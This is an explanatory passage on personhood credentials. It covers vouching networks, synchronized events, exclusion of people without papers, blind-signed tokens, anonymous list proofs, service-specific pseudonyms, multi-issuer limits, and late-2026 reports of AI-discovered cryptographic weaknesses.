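### Vouching by acquaintances

A vouching system does not need a government or a biometric scanner. It starts with some trusted members, and newcomers join when enough existing members vouch for them. Vouching is good evidence that a person exists, but Adler and colleagues warn that it is much weaker evidence that the person is new. Somebody can join once through colleagues and again through a sports club under another name, even if everyone who vouches for them is honest.

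Duniter, software for running cryptocurrencies that pay members a kind of basic income, offers a rare chance to quantify dishonest vouching. The payments give members a reason to invent people. In Ğ1, the first currency built on Duniter, a newcomer needs certifications from five members, who are supposed to know them well. Each member can certify at most 100 people. The newcomer must also be within five steps of at least 80% of the network's best-connected members, counting each certification as one step. The system stores no biometrics, but it records who vouched for whom.

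Isenmann (2025), in *Analysis of the Sybil defense of Duniter-based cryptocurrencies*, calculated how many fake members a group of colluders could create under a simplified version of these rules. The worst case is about 20 billion, but it would require every one of the best-connected members to have certified all the attackers. Isenmann then simulated attacks by 100,000 random groups of five on the real Ğ1 network of April 2020, which had 2,590 members. A typical group could create about 100 fake members, and a few groups could create about 1,500.

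The distance rule explains the gap. Five attackers with 100 certifications each can admit up to 100 fakes, since every fake needs a certification from all five. Those fakes could in principle admit others, but they are usually too far from the well-connected members. A hundred fakes is still twenty per attacker, and it isn't an upper limit, because Isenmann simulated a simple strategy that he calls inefficient. But he left out a rule that makes members wait five days between certifications. With that rule, each attacker would need about 500 days to use 100 certifications, which gives other members time to notice.

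Other defences analyse the shape of the whole network. They assume that honest people are closely connected and have few links to fakes, so a short random walk from a trusted member rarely ends at a fake. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) cites work by Schoenebeck and colleagues showing that attacks at the edge of the network defeat these methods. Honest newcomers also tend to be at the edge, where a genuine group of friends with few outside contacts can resemble a cluster of fakes.

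Adler and colleagues suggest adding a light biometric check, such as software that compares profile pictures visible only to a few trusted contacts. This would help in a small community. But at Daugman's benchmark for faces, a newcomer to a network the size of Ğ1 in 2020 would already match two or three strangers, and someone would have to look into each match.

### Events that everyone attends at once

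At a pseudonym party, people get an anonymous account by turning up in person. Organisers can stop them from registering twice by marking them with ink, or by holding all the gatherings at the same time and giving each person one token on the way out, since nobody can be in two places at once. PoPCoin and a later cryptocurrency, Encointer, both enrol people this second way. The guarantee of one token per person lasts only until the next event, so people have to keep attending. Organisers could also give tokens to people who never came, so someone has to watch the organisers.

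Online events avoid the travel but lose the physical guarantee of meeting in person. Idena, another cryptocurrency project, has its members log in at the same time and solve a batch of picture puzzles within a couple of minutes. One person can solve only so many puzzles in that time, which limits how many identities they can maintain alone. AI systems that solve such puzzles would remove the limit. Idena's best-known problem, however, was that people bought control of other people's identities.

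A newer design replaces the puzzles with checks by other people. *How Polkadot Proof of Personhood Works* (Thiolliere, 2026) explains Humanity, a mechanism that the blockchain platform Polkadot is testing. To register, a person either puts down a deposit or uses a phone whose software can verify the device. At a fixed time each week, the system randomly assigns players to live groups of six. The players take turns inventing a gesture that the other five must copy, and then approve or reject one another. After two rounds with different partners, a player can have up to ten approvals. Approvals from people the system already recognises are weighted differently from those of newcomers.

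A player counts as present that week if their approvals outweigh the rejections. Each consecutive week of attendance adds one more point than the last, and consecutive absences subtract points in the same way. Someone who attends three games, misses one and attends two more has scores of 1, 3, 6, 5, 6 and 8. The system recognises a player as a person once they reach a certain score, and suspends that recognition after too many absences.

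Random grouping makes it harder for colluders to vouch for one another. If 10% of players were colluding, the chance that at least three of a player's five partners were colluders would be under 1% in each round. If 30% were colluding, the chance would be about 16%. The defence therefore weakens quickly as colluders become more numerous, and it is weakest when the network is small and new. Thiolliere accepts that collusion remains possible and that the design still needs simulations and adversarial testing. One of the design's rules counts a player as present when nobody else turns up, and Thiolliere says the designers should examine this rule as part of the security model.

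AI is a more serious threat to this game than collusion. Copying an unexpected gesture on camera used to be decent evidence of a live person, and NIST guidance recommended something similar for remote identity checks. Adler and colleagues warned that lifelike avatars could increasingly mimic such movements, and models such as Tavus's Griffin have since made that more plausible. Nobody has published a test of such a model in the gesture game, and suspicious players who know what to look for should do better than the callers in Tavus's trial. But if avatars can pass, one operator can attend any number of groups at once, which isn't possible at gatherings in a town square. Only the deposits and phones would then limit the number of fakes, and an operator with enough money could supply both.

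### People whom enrolment leaves out

Any check strict enough to stop cheats will also turn away some honest people. Checks based on documents can exclude people without official identification. Adler and colleagues put their number at around 850 million, citing an earlier edition of the World Bank's *Global Dataset*. The World Bank's *Global progress in identification* now gives a figure of more than 800 million, or about one person in ten. Over half of them are children whose births were never registered, which leaves at most about 400 million adults.

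Adults without identification are concentrated in certain places and groups. About 80% of adults in sub-Saharan Africa have identification, but the share is below 70% in nine countries there. In Niger, it is 20 percentage points higher among men than among women. About 41% of adults without identification say they can't buy a SIM card as a result, so they may be unable to prove personhood by either passport or phone number.

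Computers can't check every official document, either. According to the same source, 2.9 billion people have no access to a digital identity that works for online transactions. In the surveyed countries where such identities exist, only about 32% of adults told the World Bank they had one.

Refugees may have lost their documents, or their documents may come from a state they have fled that won't replace them. Adler and colleagues single out refugees as likely to struggle both to obtain a credential and to keep it. They recommend that credentials survive changes of citizenship and residence, and that issuers test their fallback procedures thoroughly. A credential based on a national tax number survives those changes only if the state cooperates with people who have left.

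Biometrics could help enrol people without papers, since nearly everyone has irises or fingerprints. Aid agencies such as the Red Cross have a similar need, because they must give supplies once to each person, with or without papers. But applicants have to reach a scanner, and biometric errors don't affect everyone equally. Daugman reports that the randomness in iris patterns varies between ethnic groups from about 225 to 265 bits, with a West African sample near the bottom at 228. His estimates of how many people a system can enrol imply that, at the same threshold, two people at the low end are nearly 60 times as likely to match falsely as two at the high end. Even the higher rate is tiny if the system uses both eyes and a strict threshold, but the difference could determine who gets turned away if it uses one eye or a loose threshold.

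NIST found, reassuringly, that race, sex and eye colour were poor predictors of whether the program failed to recognise somebody. However, the racial comparison covered only Black and white people, and Black women made up 1.9% of the data. Such misses also matter less here than false matches, because a miss mostly helps someone who returns to enrol again, while a false match excludes a newcomer.

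Identical twins are another test case, and about 1% of people have one. Daugman notes that face recognition programs failed completely to tell twins apart, while traditional iris codes distinguish them about as well as they distinguish strangers. NIST reports his later warning that some newer iris programs based on deep learning produce noticeably more similar scores for twins. World's white paper says the project was replacing parts of its own process with deep learning, so results for traditional iris codes don't show how well its current system tells twins apart.

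An applicant who is falsely matched to someone already enrolled needs a way to appeal. A reviewer would want to compare the two people, but a search that protects privacy by outputting only "match" doesn't show whom the applicant resembled. Opening the older record would help the applicant but reduce the other person's privacy. The easiest remedy is a second scan under better conditions, though it won't help if the two irises really produce similar codes.

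Vouching and events help a different set of people. A refugee without papers may have friends who can vouch, but to join Ğ1 the refugee would need five members who know them well and are close enough to the centre of the network. Polkadot's game requires a suitable device, a reliable connection for live video, the same free hour each week and the ability to copy gestures. People who leave a deposit can skip the phone check but must still meet the other requirements. Physical gatherings require no phone, but they are hard to attend for people who are ill, can't take time off or live far from a town.

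Each method excludes different people, so several kinds of issuer would give more people a way to get a credential. But the credential limit applies to each issuer separately, so someone with a passport, a nearby Orb and a wide circle of friends could get three credentials while someone with none of these struggles to get one.

Adler and colleagues also suggest that services require a credential only for extra features and leave the basic service open. For example, a forum could let anyone post but mark members who hold a credential as verified. This protects people who can't enrol, but it also lets fake accounts keep posting, and readers may come to discount everyone without the mark.

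## Proving possession without being traced

By the end of enrolment, the issuer often knows who the holder is because it has read their passport or scanned their eyes. Unlinkability means that this knowledge must not help anyone trace the holder later. An ordinary digital ID does not provide this protection. Cryptographers can provide it with tokens that the issuer signs without seeing them, or with a list of keys and a proof that the holder knows the secret behind one of them.

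### The trail left by an ordinary digital ID

A digital driving licence is a file on a phone that contains the holder's details and a digital signature. The licensing authority computes the signature from the rest of the file with a private key that only it has, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The phone has its own key pair, and the file includes the phone's public key. The phone signs a fresh message from the service with its private key, which shows that nobody has copied the file from another device.

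Current formats let holders withhold fields, so they can prove that they are over 18 without giving their names. A service can ask for a state-issued identity credential without requesting any fields, as *Clear Human Web* points out. But the phone still has to send the issuer's signature and its own public key. Both are long numbers, unique to the holder and the same at every service, so they work like a serial number. Two services that compare records can tell that they have the same visitor, and an issuer that kept a copy of the numbers can look up the holder's name.

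Matteo Frigo and abhi shelat of Google raised the same concern about mobile driving licences, according to Biometric Update's *Google researchers build zero knowledge proof scheme with mDocs*. Strong cryptography doesn't prevent tracing if it serves another purpose. Adler and colleagues give the example of Estonia's national ID card, which people use to sign contracts and which isn't designed to hide who signed.

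Issuing many copies of the same credential partly solves this problem. *Fooling Relying Parties of the EUDI Wallet Architecture* (2026) describes how EU wallets can receive a batch of copies, each with its own device key, and present each copy only once. Two services then see different copies and can't match them. But the issuer made every copy and can record who received each one. If it shares that record with a service, the service can identify the holder.

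### Tokens that the issuer signs without seeing

Chaum's carbon-lined envelope has an exact counterpart in arithmetic. The version below uses RSA, a signature scheme from 1977. The issuer publishes two numbers, n and e, where n is the product of two large secret primes, and keeps a third number, d, secret. It chooses these numbers so that raising a number to the power e and then raising the result to the power d gives back the original number, if you keep only the remainder after dividing by n (written "mod n").

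1. The holder's phone picks a long random number t, the token. It puts t through a hash function, which scrambles data in a way that nobody knows how to reverse, and obtains h.
2. The phone picks another random number, r, and sends the issuer b = h · r^e mod n.
3. The issuer checks that the holder has enrolled and has some allowance left. It returns b^d mod n, which equals h^d · r mod n because the powers e and d cancel out for r.
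4. The phone divides by r. This leaves s = h^d mod n, an ordinary RSA signature on h.
5. Later, the phone gives t and s to a service. The service computes h from t, checks that s^e mod n equals h, and checks that nobody has already spent t there.

In a small example, n = 33, e = 3, d = 7 and h = 5, and the phone picks r = 2. It sends 5 · 2^3 = 40, which is 7 mod 33. The issuer returns 7^7 mod 33, which is 28. The phone divides this by 2 to get 14, and the service confirms that 14^3 mod 33 is 5.

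Suppose the issuer and the service pool their records. The issuer's log shows that Alice sent the number 7, and the service's log shows a token with the hash 5. That token could be Alice's, if her phone picked r = 2. But a token with the hash 4 would also have produced a 7 if her phone had picked r = 10. For any number in the issuer's log and any token in the service's log, exactly one value of r connects the two. Because the phone picked r at random and then deleted it, every token fits every request equally well. More computing power wouldn't help them find Alice's token, because the records don't contain that information.

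The issuer therefore learns who asked for tokens, when, and how many. The service learns that an issuer it accepts signed this token and that nobody has spent it there before. Without the hash in the first step, anyone could forge a token by picking a signature s, computing s^e and presenting the result as the token. The hash prevents this because the forger would also have to find a t that hashes to that result.

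Websites already use such tokens under a standard called Privacy Pass, which Cloudflare and Apple have deployed. The website sends a challenge listing the issuers it accepts, the browser answers with a token, and the website checks the token's signature without contacting the issuer. Today's issuers confirm only that someone solved a puzzle or has a genuine device. *Clear Human Web* proposes adding an issuer that checks people's state-issued identity. But a single-use token doesn't let a forum recognise a returning member, so banning someone requires a service-specific pseudonym as well.

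### Proving that you are on the list

In the other construction, the holder's phone generates a secret number x and computes a public key Y = g^x. The number g is public, and the arithmetic uses a system, such as an elliptic curve, in which nobody has published a practical way to compute x from Y. After enrolment, the issuer adds Y to a list. To use the credential, the phone must show that it holds the secret number for some key on the list, without revealing which key.

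The simplest case has a single key. The phone picks a random k and sends T = g^k. The service replies with a random number c, the challenge. The phone sends back z = k + c · x, and the service checks that g^z = T · Y^c. Someone who knows x can always pass this check, and z doesn't reveal x because the random k masks it.

A cheat who knew the challenge c in advance could also pass, by picking z and then computing the T that makes the equation work. This is why the prover must send T before seeing c. The same method can hide a person in a list.

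Suppose the list contains Ana, Ben and Carla, and Ben wants to prove that he is on it. His phone picks challenges for Ana's and Carla's keys in advance and uses them to fake those two conversations. It starts a real one for Ben's key, then sends all three opening numbers to the service. The service picks a single number, and the three challenges must add up to it. Two are already fixed, so the service's number determines the third, which the phone can answer only because it holds Ben's secret. All three conversations check out and look exactly as they would if Ana's or Carla's had been the real one, so the service can tell that someone on the list is present but not who. An outsider would have to fake all three, and challenges picked in advance would add up to the service's number only by extraordinary luck.

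In practice, the phone computes the service's number by hashing the opening numbers together with the service's name, so the whole proof fits in one message. Including the name stops one website from replaying the proof at another.

For a list of 18 million people, this simple version would produce a proof with 18 million parts, so designers compress the list. The issuer hashes the keys in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one number is left. Twenty-five rounds are enough for 18 million people. The phone proves that it knows a secret and a chain of 25 hashes leading from its own key to the final number, again without revealing either.

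Phones often keep keys in a security chip that produces only one standard type of signature, ECDSA, and cannot be used to compute a value such as k + c · x. Faz-Hernández, Ladd and Maram (2021) designed a protocol that works with these chips. The chip signs as usual, and software proves that the signature is valid under a public key without revealing the key. The protocol combines this with a compact proof that the hidden key is on a list.

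In this construction, the issuer and the service can't work out who made a proof by pooling their records, because the proof fits everyone on the issuer's list of enrolled people equally well. The table compares what a service receives under each method with what the issuer could add.

| Method | What the service receives | What pooling records reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary digital ID | The same signature and device key on every visit | The holder's name, and their visits to other services |
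| Single-use copies | A new signature and device key each time | The holder's name, if the issuer kept a record of the copies |
| Blind-signed tokens | A new token and signature each time | That the visitor is one of the people who requested tokens |
| Proof of being on a list | A new proof each time | That the visitor is one of the people on the list |

### From proof on paper to proof on a phone

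The definition of a personhood credential states unlinkability in one sentence, but a security proof needs a more exact statement. *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) provides one using ideal functionalities. An ideal functionality is an imagined, perfectly honest party that handles every request and reveals only what it should. A real protocol is secure if an attacker can achieve nothing against it that they couldn't also achieve with that party in charge. The framework covers limits on multiple identities and unlinkability between contexts, and includes efficient constructions that meet these definitions.

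Choudhuri and colleagues combine personhood credentials with credentials that people issue to one another to record real-world relationships and reputation. A holder could then show that they are a unique person and that others have dealt with them. They could also add a certified attribute, such as their age. The framework assumes that the issuer has checked that each holder is unique.

Most governments have already issued IDs in ordinary formats and may not want to start signing blind tokens or publishing lists of keys. *Anonymous Credentials from ECDSA* (Frigo and shelat, 2024) describes a way to use those IDs unchanged. The phone runs the checks that the service would have run, then sends a zero-knowledge proof that the ID passed instead of the ID itself. Google (2025) listed the steps for proving that the holder of a Massachusetts licence is over 18. The phone verifies the state's signature,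 finds its own public key in the file, verifies that its key signed the current session, and confirms that the signed file contains the age field. The service never sees the signature or the device key, the numbers that make an ordinary ID traceable.

Speed used to be the obstacle, because ECDSA uses arithmetic that is poorly suited to zero-knowledge proofs. According to Google's slides, an earlier general-purpose tool took 140 seconds for a single signature. Frigo and shelat cut this to 0.06 seconds. A complete proof about a licence took 1.17 seconds to produce on a Pixel 6 phone and 0.68 seconds to check, according to eid-privacy (2025), a website that compares such systems. In a later talk, *Privacy-preserving digital identity*, shelat said producing one took under 0.7 seconds, which is quick enough for logging in to a website. Crescent, a rival system, needs a one-off calculation for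 each licence, which took 140 seconds and 1.1 gigabytes on a workstation.

The same technique could prove that someone holds a valid ID without proving anything about their age. That would show personhood but not limit how many accounts the person opens. To set a limit, the phone would also have to compute a service-specific pseudonym inside the same proof.

### What can still give a holder away

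The mathematics guarantees only that a token or proof fits every member of a group equally well. A person may still be traceable if the group is small or if other details of the visit single them out.

The most obvious leak is the network address, which a website sees with every request. Two websites that see the same home network address on the same evening can guess that they have the same visitor, whatever credential the visitor used. *Clear Human Web* lists this as a limit of its design and says that only Tor, a network that relays traffic through several computers to hide its origin, removes it.

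Timing matters most with tokens. If a phone requests a token and uses it ten seconds later, the issuer's and the service's logs will contain closely matching times. The more people an issuer serves, the less such a match reveals. If 18 million people each request tokens once a month at random moments, about 400 do so in any given minute. With 10,000 people, there is about one request every four minutes, so a holder who requests and uses a token within the same minute is probably the only candidate. Phones can avoid this by fetching tokens well ahead of time.

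Small groups of holders are a problem even when timing reveals nothing. Suppose a website recognises a browser configuration that one visitor in 100,000 has. About 180 people would match in a group of 18 million holders, but in a group of 10,000, probably nobody else would. This counts against having many small issuers, which Adler and colleagues favour for other reasons, because each holder would have fewer people to hide among.

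The issuer's name can also reveal information about the holder. A token signed by a government suggests where the holder lives, and one signed by a refugee association or a church could be much more sensitive. The phone could prove that the holder is on one of several issuers' lists without revealing which, but only if the service accepts all of those issuers on the same terms.

A dishonest issuer can also trace people without breaking the blind signature, by using a different signing key for each person. The service would see which public key fits the token, and that key would identify the holder. An issuer that keeps a list could do the same by giving Alice's phone a special version of the list and watching for proofs that refer to it. The defence is to make every phone and service use the same published key or list, and to let outsiders check that they do. Even an honest issuer has to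 avoid changing its signing key too often, because if the key changes every day, a token reveals the day on which the holder got it.

Credentials issued in batches have a subtler weakness. *Clear Human Web* cites work showing that a malicious issuer can trace users through the values it signs. Each copy contains numbers that are supposed to be random, but an issuer that picks them could insert an encrypted serial number instead. The holder would see no difference, but any service with the decryption key could recognise the same person behind different copies, even without the issuer's records. RSA blind signatures prevent this because only one signature fits a given token and key. Frigo and shelat's proof avoids it by keeping the signed values on the phone.

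Unlinkability also makes some checks harder for honest services. *Fooling Relying Parties of the EUDI Wallet Architecture* is mainly about "pooling", in which people combine credentials from different phones in one presentation. Since each copy of a credential has its own device key, a service that asks for proof of personhood and proof of age can't readily tell whether both came from the same person.

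### How well the cryptographic premise holds up

All these constructions rely on Adler and colleagues' premise that AI can't break strong cryptography. In late 2026, AI systems produced several results relevant to this premise, and false rumours circulated at the same time.

In October, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT. The problem is to set n yes-or-no variables so that they satisfy a list of conditions, each involving up to three variables. The hypothesis held that every method needs time that grows like 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero. Anthropic also published a refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). This sounded alarming because finding an RSA key or reversing a hash function can be rewritten as a 3-SAT problem.

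OpenAI's algorithm is too slow to be a practical attack. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the exponent in its running time as a constant times n · log log n / √(log n). If that constant were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, the exponent for a problem with a million variables would be about 0.97n, hardly better than trying every combination. It would fall to half of n only at around 10^77 variables. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow writes that he expects no version of the algorithm will ever beat existing 3-SAT solvers.

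Confidence in RSA never depended on the hypothesis either, because the best published factoring methods already take far less than exponential time, and people choose key lengths with that in mind. The refutation did have one consequence for cryptography. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, mentions new attacks on "structured lattices" that use the refutation and run in slightly less than exponential time. Several newer encryption standards rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, but RSA, elliptic curves and hash functions do not.

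Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that Anthropic published four papers on lattices at the end of November, after two weeks of rumours that included false claims of a break in RSA. One paper describes a faster attack for a future quantum computer. CIRG calculated that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to work against even the smallest versions of the current standards. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the attack becomes efficient only for lattices with an extremely large internal structure, while the standards use small, fixed sizes.

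AI has also helped with factoring, though only on a small scale. Stephen Weis used Claude, Anthropic's model, to adapt existing software and factored an 896-bit number in ten days, using about 30 years of total graphics-processor time (Eisele, *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, 2026). Factoring a 2,048-bit RSA key would take tens of billions of times as much computing, by the standard estimate for the best published method. As of 28 November, nobody had published a way to break a full-size key, according to America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026).

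The more serious evidence against the premise came in December. On 2 December, three US government bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses "are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed". The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the post-quantum standards, which NIST chose to withstand quantum computers, were unaffected. They did not name any algorithm or publish their methods.

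The companies support a faster move to the post-quantum standards because these rely on different mathematics. This suggests that designers of personhood credentials should worry about the older public-key schemes that the standards are meant to replace, chiefly RSA and elliptic curves, though it doesn't establish that either is affected. The NSA's guidance offers some reassurance about RSA. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the guidance allows 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that can't yet upgrade, which the agency would be unlikely to do if it thought large RSA keys were about to fail. Still, the companies consulted the government on what to disclose, so their silence about an algorithm is weak evidence that it is safe.

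Elliptic curves matter more for existing digital IDs, because ECDSA depends on them. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that the companies did not say whether elliptic curves are affected. They did say that NIST's post-quantum signature standards are unaffected. One of those standards relies entirely on the hash functions in common use, so if the companies are right, those hash functions should be unaffected too.

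Quantum computers are a separate, older threat. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a sufficiently large quantum computer could factor numbers and recover elliptic-curve secrets efficiently. Hash functions would lose some strength but remain usable. Recht (2026), in *Cryptopocalypse*, is skeptical of the threat, arguing that no quantum computer has factored a number larger than 15 and that plenty of people think a useful one will never exist. That may be right, but Recht wrote on 1 December, before the government's announcement, which described the AI discoveries as coming "alongside the existing concerns about quantum computing". Doubts about quantum computers don't make the new weaknesses less serious if exploiting them doesn't require one.

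On this evidence, AI has found weaknesses in the cryptography that people use, but we don't know whether they are severe enough to let someone forge a credential.

The damage from a cryptographic break would depend on the construction. Someone who broke the issuer's RSA key could forge unlimited blind-signed tokens, but couldn't trace tokens people had already spent, because that protection doesn't depend on RSA being hard to break. If someone recovered the secrets behind a published list of keys, they could impersonate everyone on it. They could also compute each person's service-specific pseudonyms and use them to identify that person's old accounts. A list of hashed secrets would avoid that particular danger.

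eid-privacy describes the proof system in Frigo and shelat's method as safe against quantum computers, but the government's ECDSA signature it relies on is not. Anyone who could forge that signature could create credentials for people who don't exist, and the proof would hide the forgery. A service that sees only the proof can't ask the issuer whether the credential is on file, as it could with an ordinary ID.

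An issuer can stop forgery by switching to a new signature scheme and reissuing credentials, which is easier if they expire often. But Ryan notes that post-quantum signatures are spreading more slowly than post-quantum encryption, which is more urgent because messages recorded today could be decrypted later. NIST's new signature standards also include no blind version, so a token issuer can't directly replace RSA with one of them. CIRG advises building systems so that operators can replace one scheme quickly without redesigning the rest. For personhood credentials, choosing how to protect anonymity is more urgent than choosing a signature scheme, because no later upgrade can hide an account that somebody has already traced.

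## Counting each person once at each service

If a forum knows only that a person is on the issuer's list, it can't tell whether they already have an account. To check, it needs the person's service-specific pseudonym, which stays the same at that forum but is different at every other service.

### Computing the pseudonym

The holder's phone hashes the name of the service to get a number, then raises that number to the power of the secret number behind the credential. *A Brief Note on Cryptographic Pseudonyms for Anonymous Credentials* (Mayrhofer, Lehmann and shelat, 2025) describes this calculation for the EU wallet, the identity app that every EU member state must offer.

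A toy example uses arithmetic modulo 23, which keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23. The holder's secret is 6, and the hash function turns the forum's name into 2 and a shop's name into 3.

- At the forum, the phone computes 2^6 = 64, which is 18 mod 23.
- At the shop, it computes 3^6 = 729, which is 16 mod 23.

If the holder tries to open a second forum account next month, the phone gets 18 again, and the forum finds 18 already in its records. The shop has received only 16 from the holder.

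With numbers this small, the forum could still trace its member. It would compute 2^1, 2^2 and so on until 2^6 gave 18, then work out 3^6 and ask the shop about customer 16. Real systems use secrets about 77 digits long, which makes this search impractical. Small numbers would also produce false duplicates. The example allows only 11 pseudonyms at each service, so the forum would have to turn away its twelfth member even if all twelve were different people.

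A good hash function also turns names into numbers whose relationship nobody knows. In the example, though, 3 equals 2^8 mod 23, so anyone who noticed this could raise the forum's 18 to the power of 8 and get the shop's 16 without learning the secret.

Mayrhofer and colleagues define the privacy goal as a guessing game. A service picks two holders, Alice and Bob, and a coin toss decides which of them registers. The service sees the new pseudonym and can also ask for Alice's and Bob's pseudonyms at as many other services as it likes. The scheme is private if the service, even with the issuer's help, can't guess noticeably better than chance who registered.

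A cheat could send the forum a made-up pseudonym, so the phone adds a zero-knowledge proof that it computed the pseudonym from the secret in a valid credential and the forum's own number. The phone must also check which service is asking, because otherwise a dating site could request a visitor's forum pseudonym and learn which forum member the visitor is. Mayrhofer and colleagues suggest that the phone take the service's name from the site's security certificate.

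When pseudonyms are made by raising numbers to a secret power, a large future quantum computer could recover the secret from a single old pseudonym and compute all of that person's other pseudonyms, linking accounts opened years earlier. Mayrhofer and colleagues also describe a version that scrambles the secret and the service's name together with a hash function, which should avoid this. This version needs a more general kind of proof, but it works with the ID formats that governments already issue.

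### One secret for each person

The count depends on how well the issuer controls the secrets. Someone who obtained five secrets could open five times as many accounts as a service meant to allow, and every proof would be valid. The issuer therefore has to make sure, without learning the secrets, that each person gets only one and keeps it.

*Cryptographic Pseudonyms*, by Bernstein, Longley and colleagues, describes a design in which the phone picks a random number and sends it to the issuer in disguised form. The issuer adds another random number and signs the disguised total, which becomes the credential's secret. The holder can't choose this secret, and the issuer never sees it. When the credential is renewed, the issuer must check that the new one contains the same secret. According to Mayrhofer and colleagues, the issuer can either keep a disguised copy of the secret for comparison or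 have the phone transfer the secret from the old credential without revealing it.

Crites, Kiayias and Sarencheh (2024) proposed another approach, which became *SyRA* (2025). A group of issuers jointly turns a person's existing identifier into a secret key. The identifier can be easy to guess, like a tax number, because the key also depends on the issuers' secrets. The same identifier always produces the same key, so the issuers don't need to keep a record of who has enrolled. With the key, the person can create one pseudonym for each service without contacting the issuers again.

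This makes a lost key easy to replace, since the person can go back with the same identifier and get the same key. But it also means the key doesn't depend on a secret that only the holder knows. If enough of the issuers conspired, they could presumably compute the key for any identifier and use it to find that person's accounts.

### Caps, rate limits and bans

A service can change what it counts by changing what the phone puts through the hash function. The table gives some options for the forum.

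| What the phone hashes | What each holder gets | What happens if the forum bans one pseudonym |
|---|---|---|
| The forum's name | One account | The holder can't return with that secret |
| The name and a number from 1 to 3 | Three accounts that the forum can't connect | The holder keeps the other two |
| The name and the current week | One account a week | The ban lapses when the week ends |
| The name, the date and a number from 1 to 20 | Twenty posts a day that the forum can't connect | The holder loses one post |
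| A name shared by several services | One account across all of them | The holder can't return to any of them |

The numbered versions let people keep parts of their lives separate. Mayrhofer and colleagues describe a shopper who wants separate accounts for family and business purchases. The phone proves that its number is between 1 and 3 without revealing the number, so the shop can enforce the cap but can't tell that the two accounts belong to one customer. Adler and colleagues ask whether people should sometimes have a right to several verified accounts instead of leaving the choice to the service.

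The daily version is a rate limit. Someone posting a twenty-first time would have to reuse a number, which would produce a pseudonym the forum had already received that day. Internet engineers have drafted standards for rate-limited tokens that work this way, but *Clear Human Web* reports that two of the drafts expired in September 2026, six months after their last revision. It also mentions a harsher design in which using a credential too often at one service reveals its owner. That would deter cheating, but an honest person could lose their anonymity if their phone miscounted.

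Including a date also limits what a service can learn about its regular visitors. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that a website could change its context every day, so that it couldn't connect Monday's visit with Tuesday's. But then it also couldn't recognize someone it had banned the day before.

*Cryptographic Personas* (Thomas, Kempinski and colleagues, 2025) offers a way around this trade-off. Users can take on a new, unlinkable persona whenever they like, and a user who breaks the community's rules can lose the ability to post anonymously without anyone learning who they are. The team built this into the messaging apps Signal and Slack, and moved the slowest calculations to a preparation stage to reduce delays while chatting. They report that the system is efficient enough to deploy.

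*Clear Human Web* proposes a design for the first EU wallets that uses blind-signed tokens without a pseudonym for each website, so a website can end an abusive user's session but can't impose a lasting ban. The issuer could refuse that user more tokens, but it never sees the abuse.

Pseudonyms also protect against holders who share a credential deliberately. Bernstein and colleagues point out that locking a credential into a phone doesn't stop the phone's owner from rigging it to answer requests from strangers. If every use looked new, one such owner could supply an unlimited number of bots unnoticed. With pseudonyms, a thousand strangers borrowing the same credential would all appear at the forum as 18 and have to share one account, though they could still open accounts at a thousand different services.

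### Why not a single issuer?

All these limits apply to each credential, so the count would be more exact with only one issuer. Adler and colleagues still prefer a few issuers, each with a strict limit, to either a single issuer or unlimited credentials.

If issuers set no limit on credentials per person, they wouldn't have to check whether an applicant was new, so they would need to keep almost no data. A lost credential would also hardly matter. But anyone the forum banned could get another credential and return the same afternoon. Much the same can happen if an issuer officially allows one credential per person but enforces the limit carelessly.

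With a single issuer, people who object to its methods, such as an eye scan, must accept them or go without a credential. The issuer also has no competitors, so it is under less pressure to act honestly. People who lose a credential can't get one elsewhere, which gives the issuer a reason to store more identifying information so that it can replace the right credential.

The compromise allows a little cheating. A person with three accounts can rig a poll among friends but can't make a fringe opinion look like a mass movement.

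### How many people a fake crowd needs

*Clear Human Web* gives a formula for how many separate visitors one person can appear to be at a website during one validity period:

N ≤ k₁ + k₂ + … + kₙ

Here n is the number of issuers the website accepts, and each k is one issuer's quota per enrolled person. The formula holds provided every accepted issuer is honest and each person enrols with each issuer under only one pseudonym. The EU wallet does not yet enforce the one-pseudonym limit.

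If a forum accepts three issuers and allows one account per credential, a person with a credential from each issuer can open three accounts. An organiser who wants 10,000 false accounts then needs at least 3,334 people, compared with 10,000 if the forum accepted only one issuer. With three issuers and three accounts per credential, each person could open nine accounts, and 1,112 people would be enough.

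These are minimums, reached only if every recruit qualifies with all three issuers. Adler and colleagues suggest that services choose issuers whose eligibility rules don't overlap, such as two states that each enrol only their own residents. Few people could then hold both credentials, so the organiser would need to recruit nearly one person for every account. Issuers that rely on the same identity card could also check with one another whether someone had already used it, as in the shared registry that Vozda and colleagues built. But people who choose one issuer to avoid another may not want the two to cooperate.

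A dishonest issuer is far more dangerous than a person with three credentials. Each honest issuer the forum accepts raises a person's maximum only by that issuer's quota, but a dishonest one removes the limit because it can sign for people who don't exist. The organiser then needs no recruits, and careful checks by the other two issuers don't help, because the forum accepts credentials from all three. A forum with many members from one region may still need to accept an issuer that serves them, so it has to weigh how many people the issuer would let in against how much it trusts the issuer.

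If the forum knows which issuer vouched for each account, it can suspend the accounts that depend on a corrupt issuer. But revealing the issuer gives holders less privacy. Garg, Garg and colleagues (2025) constructed credentials that hide the issuer while letting each service choose which issuers it accepts. If the forum used such a scheme and one issuer turned out to be corrupt, the forum would probably have to ask all its members to prove themselves again with that issuer excluded.

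### Expiry, lost phones and cancelled credentials

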